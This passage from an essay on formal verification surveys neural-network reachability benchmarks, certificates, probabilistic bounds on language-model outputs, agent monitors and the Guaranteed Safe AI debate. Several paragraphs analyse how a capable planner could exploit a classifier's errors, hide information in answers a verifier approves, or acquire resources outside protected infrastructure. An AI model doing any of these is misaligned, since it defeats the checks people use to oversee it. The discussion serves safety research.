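| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | Gap of 79 to 100 m, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | Square with sides of 0.05 | 50 | 7 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | Every variable known to within 0.01 | 30 | 3 s |
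| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Square with sides of 0.2 | 30 | 2 s or 135 s, depending on training |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | Positions and velocities from −0.4 to 0.4, no rotation | 50 | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | Square with sides of 36 m, velocities up to 0.28 m/s in each direction | 40 | None |

In the cruise control benchmark, a network controls a car following another that suddenly brakes. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it commands an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 m plus however far the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 m in total at the initial speed of 30 m/s. All four tools proved this, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

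The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only five seconds. In that time the lead car slows from 32 to about 23 m/s. By the benchmark's equations, if the following car held its speed, the smallest possible gap would shrink from 79 to 67 m, so that car would also pass. It would first break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The proof shows that the network does not speed up recklessly, but not that it brakes when it must. A proof by inductive invariant would have to show that it does.

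Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of this limit. The initial set also leaves little margin. At the corner of the set nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so a 2% overestimate in the first step would make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities.

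The other hard case was a pole balanced on a cart. Its controller acts 50 times a second and the requirement covers ten seconds, so a proof must cover 500 steps. CORA found one only after the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the computed sets too loose. The failure on the full initial set is consistent with compounding error, since this system had fewer variables than the quadrotor but ten times as many steps.

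Splitting the initial set helps, but the computation needed grows with the number of dimensions. CORA handled the quadrotor's whole initial set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, split the same set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for ranges 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, and covering the original set would take 10^12 sets of that size.

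The tools also refuted several properties. One benchmark involves a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically over ten one-second steps. After most new advisories, the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations, which allows as many as 59,049 sequences of choices. CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed a rule for the pilot's choices instead of checking every sequence. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, they proved safety for the two slower of four initial descent rates and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, only the slowest descent was safe. Even that proof does not cover every sequence of choices, because a different choice early on could change the later advisories.

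The set of proved, refuted and undecided cases hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

### Certificates that a network learns

A certificate proves a property for unlimited time without a list of reachable states. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, and Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains how the required conditions depend on the property. For safety, the function B is called a barrier and has to meet three conditions:

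- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 after any step.

The states where B is at most 0 then form an inductive invariant. For the first example, B(x) = |x| − 2 works. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is smallest at the target and decreases along every path towards it, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If x′ = 0.5x, then V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, because it halves at each step.

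For complicated systems, one can train a network to be the certificate. A learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a sample of states. A solver then looks for any state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and tries again. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the proof is complete, regardless of how the network was trained.

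The alternative to a certificate is to divide the state space into cells and search the resulting finite system. With 100 cells per variable, that takes 10,000 cells for two variables and 10^12 for six. A certificate doesn't need this grid. Abate writes only that this has the potential to mitigate state explosion, and the caution is justified because the solver still has to establish the conditions at every point. The solver's query also combines the controller, the laws of motion and two copies of the certificate, one for the state before the step and one for the state after.

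For the 2025 network verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues list a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and 275 parameters. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that the solver would have to handle only one kind of nonlinearity. A proof therefore holds for the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two. Another set of certificate problems has two to six variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Across these two competitions, tools proved properties over a few seconds of behaviour for systems with up to 12 variables, while the certificate problems, which concern unlimited time, had at most six.

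Circuits suit the method better. The prototype that outperformed commercial model checkers on hardware problems uses a certificate of this kind. To show that a circuit cannot keep misbehaving forever, Giacobbe and colleagues train a function that never increases and that drops whenever the circuit passes through a suspicious state. The function cannot drop forever, so the circuit passes through such states only finitely often. The solver only has to check the function over one clock cycle. The prototype was more than ten times as fast as the leading commercial tool on 29% of the problems.

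Certificates also exist for systems that involve chance. Suppose a function is never negative, is at least 1 at every bad state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%. Unlike the union bound, this limit does not grow with the number of steps. But verifying such a certificate requires bounding the function's average value over everything the system might do next, in every state that matters.

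### What verifiers can prove about a language model

There are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens and 10^500,000 that fill a context of 100,000 tokens, and an agent's state also includes the files, accounts and web pages its tools can reach. A short description of the reachable states would normally make such numbers manageable, but it doesn't help here. A model normally picks each token at random from a distribution that gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so unless the developer restricts this choice, the reachable texts are simply all those that fit in the context. The claim "the model never writes this" is then false for almost everything one might want to exclude.

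Verifiers therefore bound the probability that an answer satisfies a property. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the most developed tool, explores the tree of possible answers to one prompt. Running the model once on a partial answer gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Suppose the property is that the answer contains no private e-mail address. If the tool has found refusals with a total probability of 0.6 and answers that reveal an address with a total of 0.3, the remaining 0.1 could go either way. The probability that the property holds is then between 0.6 and 0.7. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from samples, and they tighten as the search continues.

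The tool always expands the most probable partial answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves everything above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. The number of runs stays manageable because fewer than 1,000 partial answers of the same length can each have a probability above 0.001, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. For answers of up to 32 tokens, that means fewer than 32,000 runs, and in practice several hundred were usually enough.

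They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three properties. The first required that answers of up to 16 tokens contain no address from a leaked collection of e-mails. The other two required that answers of up to 32 tokens not trigger a detector of insecure code or a classifier of toxic language, respectively. Most prompts placed a request inside an adversarial instruction of the kind people use to get round a model's training. The tool labelled a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was more than 10%, and safe otherwise. The table gives the results for 300 prompts per task.

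| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic language: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The number of parameters hardly matters, because the tool runs the model without analysing its weights. Checking a prompt took about two minutes. On toxic language, the tool identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that drew random answers with the same budget.

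These results are weak guarantees of safety. A "safe" prompt may still lead to a violation one time in ten. For Qwen3-4B on toxic language, the average lower limit was 68% and the average upper limit 91%, a gap far too wide to show that violations are rare. Each result also applies only to one prompt, one automatic judge of what counts as a violation, and the model's raw distribution. The limits do not apply to the sharper distributions that developers often sample from.

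Length is the more basic problem. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely answer has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens and about 10^−46 at 1,000. Almost all the probability then lies in answers that are each too unlikely for the search to reach, so the lower and upper limits stay close to 0 and 1. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space explodes with length. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, they drew the chain at random and bounded only the answer that followed. Even when the code drafted in the chain passed the detector, the final answer was risky for 22% of the chains from one model and 49% from another.

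Proving that a violation is possible is easier than proving that it is rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. They guide the search with a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to accompany harmful text. Even if this direction misleads the search, the total is a valid lower limit, because it includes only harmful answers that the model can give. For a request about making explosives, they showed that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives a forbidden answer with a probability of at least 4 in 10 million. Random sampling with the same budget found no such answer and gave an upper limit of about 5%, with 95% confidence. The two limits differ by a factor of about 100,000, and the true probability could lie anywhere between them.

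Upper limits become looser whenever a search has to abandon branches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) bounds the probability that a model reproduces a given passage almost word for word. Its upper limit is valid but uninformative in practice, because the abandoned branches can hold a substantial share of the probability.

All these methods unroll the model's behaviour token by token from a single prompt. None of them finds an invariant, so they prove nothing about an agent that keeps running.

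### What an invariant of an agent could say

An invariant needs variables that a program can read, and every possible step has to preserve it. Suppose an agent may spend at most $100. The only variable needed is the amount spent so far, and a gate refuses any payment that would take it above $100. The amount starts at $0 and no permitted step takes it past the limit, so the limit holds over any number of steps, whatever text the model writes. The proof also requires that the agent cannot pay without passing the gate, which is a claim about ordinary software.

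Information is harder to track than money, but labels on files can serve as variables. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it takes effect. In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and tries to send the combined file to an outsider. A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these events were independent, the combined file would have a 27.2% chance of being sensitive. But they may be dependent, for instance if the tool always misses the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case the chance is 10% + 20% = 30%, and a monitor that blocks at 30% has to use this figure.

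An exact calculation of the worst case covers every combination of true and false facts, or 2^100 for 100 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this form of state explosion by tracking only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, about 5,000 numbers. Their simplified calculation allows every case that the exact one does, so it can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The guarantee still depends on measured error rates for the tools and on the assumption that an attacker cannot make those tools fail more often.

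Over-approximation compounds here too. If a file combines ten others, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, its own chance of being sensitive is up to 100%. Secrets can also spread through the model's context, because an agent that has read one can repeat it in anything it writes later. A cautious monitor therefore has to label all of the agent's later output as sensitive, and in a long run it will end up blocking almost everything. Starting a new agent with an empty context clears the label, and so does having a person review the text before it leaves the system.

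A property such as "the agent does not deceive its user" has no agreed variable to put into the invariant. One candidate is the model's internal activity, for example the direction that Nazeri and colleagues use. They use it only to guide the search because it comes with no formal guarantee. To make it part of an invariant, someone would have to prove that activity below some threshold rules out deception, and that it stays below the threshold after every step. One such step is reading a web page written by an attacker, so the second proof would have to cover any text that fits into the context.

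## Stating the property and modelling the world

Nobody has defined deception in terms that a program can check, and a faster search would not supply the definition. The engineers who overcame state explosion mostly began with a requirement that was already precise. For example, a circuit that divides a whole number a by a positive whole number b has to return a quotient q and a remainder r such that

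a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

That line is the complete specification, whether the circuit has a thousand gates or a million. A driver has to release every lock it takes. A compiler has to produce machine code that does what the source program does.

Most proofs about networks concern robustness to small input changes. This property is easy to state because it only compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the correct answers, so a network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust. The ACAS Xu properties came closer to what engineers want, since the five inputs had physical meanings and an expert could write down when a turn is necessary. People want an advanced AI system not to deceive them or cause serious harm, and neither requirement has a comparable formula.

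### What a perfect verifier would leave open

If a verifier could decide any precisely stated question about any network in a second, state explosion would no longer matter, but the user would still have to supply the question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed description of the world. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Under either definition, people will disagree about borderline cases. Requirements that an AI never lie, or always follow instructions, raise similar problems.

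A developer can replace a rule against lying with something measurable, such as a requirement that a sales assistant never contradict a trusted database. But if a product had no customers this year, the assistant could tell a buyer that "no customer has complained this year", which would meet the specification and still mislead the buyer.

A learned substitute has its own errors, and a system that plans well can find them. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful plan in a million, and a planner considers a billion harmful plans along with many harmless ones. About a thousand harmful plans will pass. If those plans serve the planner's goal better than the harmless ones, the planner will choose one, and a perfect verifier will confirm that it meets the specification. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple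 and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for systems that plan well. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidates disagree.

### World model, specification and verifier

The case for guarantees starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For systems that could do great damage, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to give the kind of quantitative assurance that society already expects for aircraft and nuclear power stations. They call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. They describe three components and rank methods for building each one by how much safety the method would provide if it worked.

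| Component | Question it answers | Weakest version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen after this output? | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Which outcomes are acceptable? | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
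| Verifier | Does the system keep to acceptable outcomes? | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The AI system proposes an output, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. This is a larger version of the gate between agents. The approach does not require anyone to analyse the system's weights. A spending limit comes close to the strongest kind of world model, because it holds whatever happens outside the gate, as long as the gate's own software and hardware work.

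The guarantee may be a probability. A verifier might prove, for instance, that the chance of a violation is at most 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the world model weakens the result. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore requires an extremely reliable model, even if the proof contains no error.

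### Properties that are easy to write down

A year earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then turn them into ordinary code that carries a machine-checkable proof. Hardware would not run any powerful program without such a proof. They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help ensure that nothing is missing.

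"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that anything short of proof is unsafe against a capable adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This reasoning is correct for an exact finite model of a machine. But the only proof may be a check of every state, which state explosion can make impossible, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw. A proof can also miss flaws outside the model, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

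Tegmark and Omohundro start with properties that are simpler than "don't drive humanity extinct" but would still be valuable to prove, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar list. The table includes four of these properties and what a proof of each would have to assume.

| Property | What the machine checks | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The credentials, on every path through the code | The hardware runs the code correctly, and nobody has stolen the credentials |
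| A DNA synthesiser never makes certain pathogens | Each order against a list | The list is complete, and nobody assembles a pathogen from permitted pieces |
| An AI chip works only in a permitted area | Its location | Nobody can fake the location signal or alter the chip |
| An AI chip stops working after a set date | Its clock | Nobody can set the clock back |

None of these properties requires a definition of harm. The assumptions are substantial, but specialists can examine each of them separately.

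### Objections from physics and biology

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts from the difference between a system of symbols and the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. The verification did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

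Dickson considers most of the serious threats from AI too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that a biochemical design AI would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans", but Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

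Even a perfect simulator would need the initial state of the system it simulates. A team at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on initial conditions as well as physics, and that people must infer those conditions from data. Dickson replies that collecting these data is often the most difficult and expensive part of building a model.

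Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library that about a million programmers use, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says the weights of even a small language model are completely intractable for verifiers. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather list threats and ask directly whether each one is real. He says the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does and a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

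The framework deals with the point about weights by putting the network behind a gate and leaving it unanalysed. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the complaint that this only moves the problem by arguing that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing a world model, since outsiders can then dispute it, but it is not evidence that the model will be accurate.

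They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The inference is less direct than it may seem, because an attacker only needs to predict the result of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to model every harmful consequence of every output it approves.

### Designing for proof and modelling with caution

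Omohundro's main reply to Dickson was that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. They already build bridges by rules about structure, loads and materials. A proof assistant could check that a new design follows those rules, and an AI that proposes a bridge could supply the proof. This answers the objection that software and machines in general are too complicated to verify, but the rules still rest on experiments and experience. Omohundro notes that an adversary could invalidate a bridge designer's assumptions by tampering with the steel's manufacture. He also accepts that physical failures will happen, and that the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage.

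For DNA synthesis, Omohundro has in mind a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The machine would need no model of biology, because its proof would show only that it refuses to make any other sequence. This answers the objections about simulating bodies, but it gives up the claim that a proof could establish that a sequence is safe for humans. It would also slow research, because a laboratory could not make a new sequence until the board had examined it.

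Another of Omohundro's examples concerns initial conditions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and with speed v, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant if there is no friction. The position therefore never goes beyond √(2E/k) in either direction. With E = 4 and k = 2, it stays between −2 and 2 forever. The proof needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact position and speed at the start, and it involves no simulation. This is an inductive invariant, and it shows that incomplete measurements need not prevent a guarantee. It does not show that a cell or a brain has a conserved quantity that would rule out the outcomes people fear.

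Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, gave the most detailed defence of cautious models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, it might imply only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. It can use probabilities where they are known and allow a set of possibilities where they are not. Such a model is an abstraction of the real system, so a proof that the model is safe also applies to the system.

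Ammann applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, a checker would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and determine whether the pair could let the virus in. That requires a model of a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. This addresses the demand for years of simulation, though she accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

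The method still needs a sound model of how the proteins interact, which she says is beyond current capabilities. Some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, and a test of pairs could miss such a combination. Dickson also mentions that someone could cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which the test does not cover.

If a model might be wrong, a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup when they differ. The backup also makes the proof easier, because nobody has to prove anything about the main controller. The braking car, for example, needs at most 25 m to stop and covers at most 2 m between decisions, so a gate can let an unverified controller act for two more steps whenever the obstacle is at least 29 m away. The brakes can still stop the car afterwards. Ammann uses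 this design to answer Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, since a system can renew a short guarantee repeatedly. As with the taxiing aircraft, the design requires a safe state that the backup can always reach.

A mechanical lock would be a modest test of these ideas. In a discussion of the project list in *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that by the end of 2026 nobody would have a formally verified design for a lock that cannot be picked, with at least three working copies. A supporter of the approach was willing to take the bet. Other readers asked what would count as picking, and whether it would include a device that did something mechanically surprising but broke nothing. One replied that any definition would have unanticipated holes and suggested letting an arbiter decide. So even for a lock, the participants expected to need human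 judgement to decide whether the right property had been proved.

### Traffic and people

An overly cautious model of a system's environment can be useless for verification. The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, in their work on verified AI, compare device drivers with cars. A device driver interacts with its environment only through a well-defined interface, whereas a car perceives part of its surroundings through noisy sensors, and its designers do not know all the variables that matter. If the model lets other vehicles do anything, an accident may always be possible whatever the car does, and the verifier will report mostly false alarms. The three therefore recommend using probabilities where data support them, along with ranges that show how uncertain those probabilities are. They also suggest using the car's design to derive the weakest assumption about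 traffic under which the car is safe, and monitoring on the road whether that assumption holds.

They recommend starting the specification with the whole system. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but an engineer can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, then work out how accurate the camera network has to be. The contracts for sensors and controllers in the braking example follow this pattern. It works because a collision depends on positions, which engineers can measure in metres without knowing how the car recognises anything.

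Harm that passes through a person's mind has no such measure. A requirement that users end up with true beliefs would need a model of how people form beliefs. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose assigning each person a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety for all of them. But if the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost any message could lead to disaster, so the verifier has to reject nearly all messages. To shrink the set, someone has to establish that people will not react in certain ways.

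Ammann largely concedes the point. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. For chatbots, her reason is that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends the approach for domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes. Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary.

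Ammann answers that narrow guarantees can still reduce those dangers. Provably secure software and infrastructure would leave a hostile AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do damage. That is plausible, but the guarantee covers the AI's surroundings, not its conduct. Omohundro agreed with another critic that an AI that hid and acquired its own resources outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

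A gate's designers also have to consider what an untrusted system could hide in an approved answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the choice among them could convey ten bits. This protection suits a calculation with a single result, but not a request for an essay, which has an enormous number of acceptable answers.

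### A theorem about safe and trusted AGI

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot combine three properties, which they define as follows:

- **Safety:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

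The proof adapts ideas of Gödel and Turing. Suppose a system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program halts. Consider a program G that queries A about whether G itself halts. If A answers that G halts, G loops forever, and otherwise G halts at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer that G halts, because G would then loop and the answer would be false. G therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that use randomness or may never answer, and to problems in planning and finding paths through graphs.

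The theorem has little bearing on whether useful guarantees are possible. A safe system could answer "don't know" about G and still solve every problem anyone cares about, and a different system that trusted A could prove that G halts. Engineers already use sound verifiers that cannot reach an answer for some ordinary programs. The theorem also defines safety only as the absence of false claims, so a system that helped to build a weapon without stating anything untrue would count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be compatible with one another and still useful in practice.

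### The proponents' programme in 2026

The most substantial attempt to develop these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British public research agency. The programme had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team to develop the AI capabilities its approach needs. In an interview (ARIA, 2025), it said it had stopped selecting a team because it now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without its help. This weakens Dickson's argument that AI assistance will come too late, at least for writing proofs. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification.

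ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* emphasises open-source tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work quickly. Possible applications include software, hardware security and the control of physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces funding specifically for verified software. Tegmark has moved in a similar direction. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he recommends using powerful networks to write verified code instead of deploying the networks directly.

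Specifications are easiest to obtain for software, so these choices fit the proponents' own account of where guarantees work best. The research questions in ARIA's thesis still include the harder problems of determining which systems and behaviours people can model formally, and how to express safety requirements for more of them.

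## Designing for proof, and proofs written by AI

Some software has had precise specifications for decades, but most of it still has no proof because writing one took too much work. Developers can design a system so that a simple proof is enough, or find a way to write proofs with less work. They have now tried both approaches, on neural networks and on the software around them.

### The price of a hand-made proof

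A proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq avoids state explosion because it does not have to search through the states. A person supplies the argument, and the program checks each step. The argument can use induction or algebra, so its length need not depend on the number of states, but writing it is laborious.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. According to Donaldson, the proof that this code meets its specification is about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. The usual estimate of the effort is 20 person-years, or 435 lines of C per person per year. ARIA gives a higher figure, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines.

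CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does, has a lower ratio, but still more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler. Of its 42,000 lines of Rocq, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 are the proof.

Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature, reply capabilities, re-verification took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis warned in 1979 that a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long would need a proof four times as long.

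### Training a network to be provable

The seL4 developers wrote their kernel with the proof in mind, keeping it small and avoiding most concurrency. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, but developers can change the training objective to favor networks that are easier to verify.

Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training adds a second loss that comes from bound propagation. For each training image, the program bounds the network's scores over every permitted change to the image. It then assumes the worst: the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for each wrong one. A common form of the combined loss is

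(1 − κ) · loss on the actual scores + κ · loss on the worst-case scores

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts.

A small example shows why this makes proofs easier. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both equal the input x, and the output is 3a − 2b, which equals x. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range of −5 to 5. A network that passes x straight through computes the same function, but interval arithmetic gives its exact range, −1 to 1. Both networks have the same ordinary loss, but the worst-case loss computed from these intervals is lower for the second, so certified training favours weights for which quick-to-compute bounds are tight.

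Those weights make a less accurate classifier, because networks make fine distinctions partly through large terms that nearly cancel. The loss of accuracy is clear on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the best ordinary networks label more than 99% of test images correctly. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the label. A change of 8/255 means that each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which is barely visible.

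| Method | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the loss (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) | 2/255 | 80% | 63% |
| Bounds in the loss (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) | 8/255 | 53% | 35% |
| Built-in limit on sensitivity (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) | 8/255 | 55% | 40% |

Later work may have improved on these figures. Some of the loss comes from making a network robust, but most of it seems to come from making that robustness provable. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks at 8/255 without proving anything about it. Its ordinary accuracy was 94%, and it kept the right label on 74% of images under a strong standard set of attacks. The comparison somewhat favors this network, because it was far larger than the provable ones and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

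Training a system to be easier to verify works better when the task is small. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, for example, two controllers for an obstacle-avoiding robot differed only in their training, and one was far quicker to verify.

### Limits on sensitivity

The last row of the table comes from a network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. If no score can change by more than L times the size of the change to the input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Suppose the right label leads the next one by a margin m. A change of size r can lower the first score by at most L·r and raise the second by at most L·r, so the label is safe as long as

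2·L·r < m

Checking this takes one run of the network and one subtraction. The verifier doesn't need to search, even though the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general.

The constants of successive layers multiply, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 each allow a factor of 6.7, and twenty layers with a constant of 2 allow about a million. Designers therefore try to hold every layer to 1. One design replaces the usual weighted sum with a distance:

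output = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.7 and the stored weights are 0 and 1, the differences are 0.2 and 0.3, and the output is the larger difference, 0.3, plus the constant b. When no input moves by more than 0.1, no difference moves by more than 0.1, and neither does the output. The same holds for any number of such layers. If no input moves by more than 8/255, or about 0.031, a label that leads by more than 0.063 cannot change. Zhang and Jiang's network generalises this design by sorting the differences instead of keeping only the largest.

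A limit of this kind proves only that nearby inputs get similar outputs. That is roughly what people want for photographs, but often not for text, because inserting the word "not" into an instruction is a small change that should have a large effect. Setting a low limit on a language model's sensitivity to single words would make the model easier to verify but worse at interpreting text.

### A filter around an unproved network

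Control engineers often verify a small conventional program between the network and the machine, rather than the network itself. This program, called a run-time safety filter, checks every command and replaces the unsafe ones. The spending and braking gates in earlier sections are simple examples. A more refined filter uses a barrier function, the kind that proves safety over unlimited time, to change each command as little as possible.

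For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance, v the speed and a = 8 m/s² the strongest braking. The margin is

d − v²/2a

The car can stop in time as long as the margin is not negative. Under full braking, the stopping distance v²/2a shrinks by exactly the distance the car covers, so the margin stays the same. Whenever the margin is zero or more, at least one command, full braking, therefore keeps it from becoming negative. Every 0.1 seconds, the filter accepts the network's command if the margin will still be at least zero at the end of the step. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the closest one that meets this condition.

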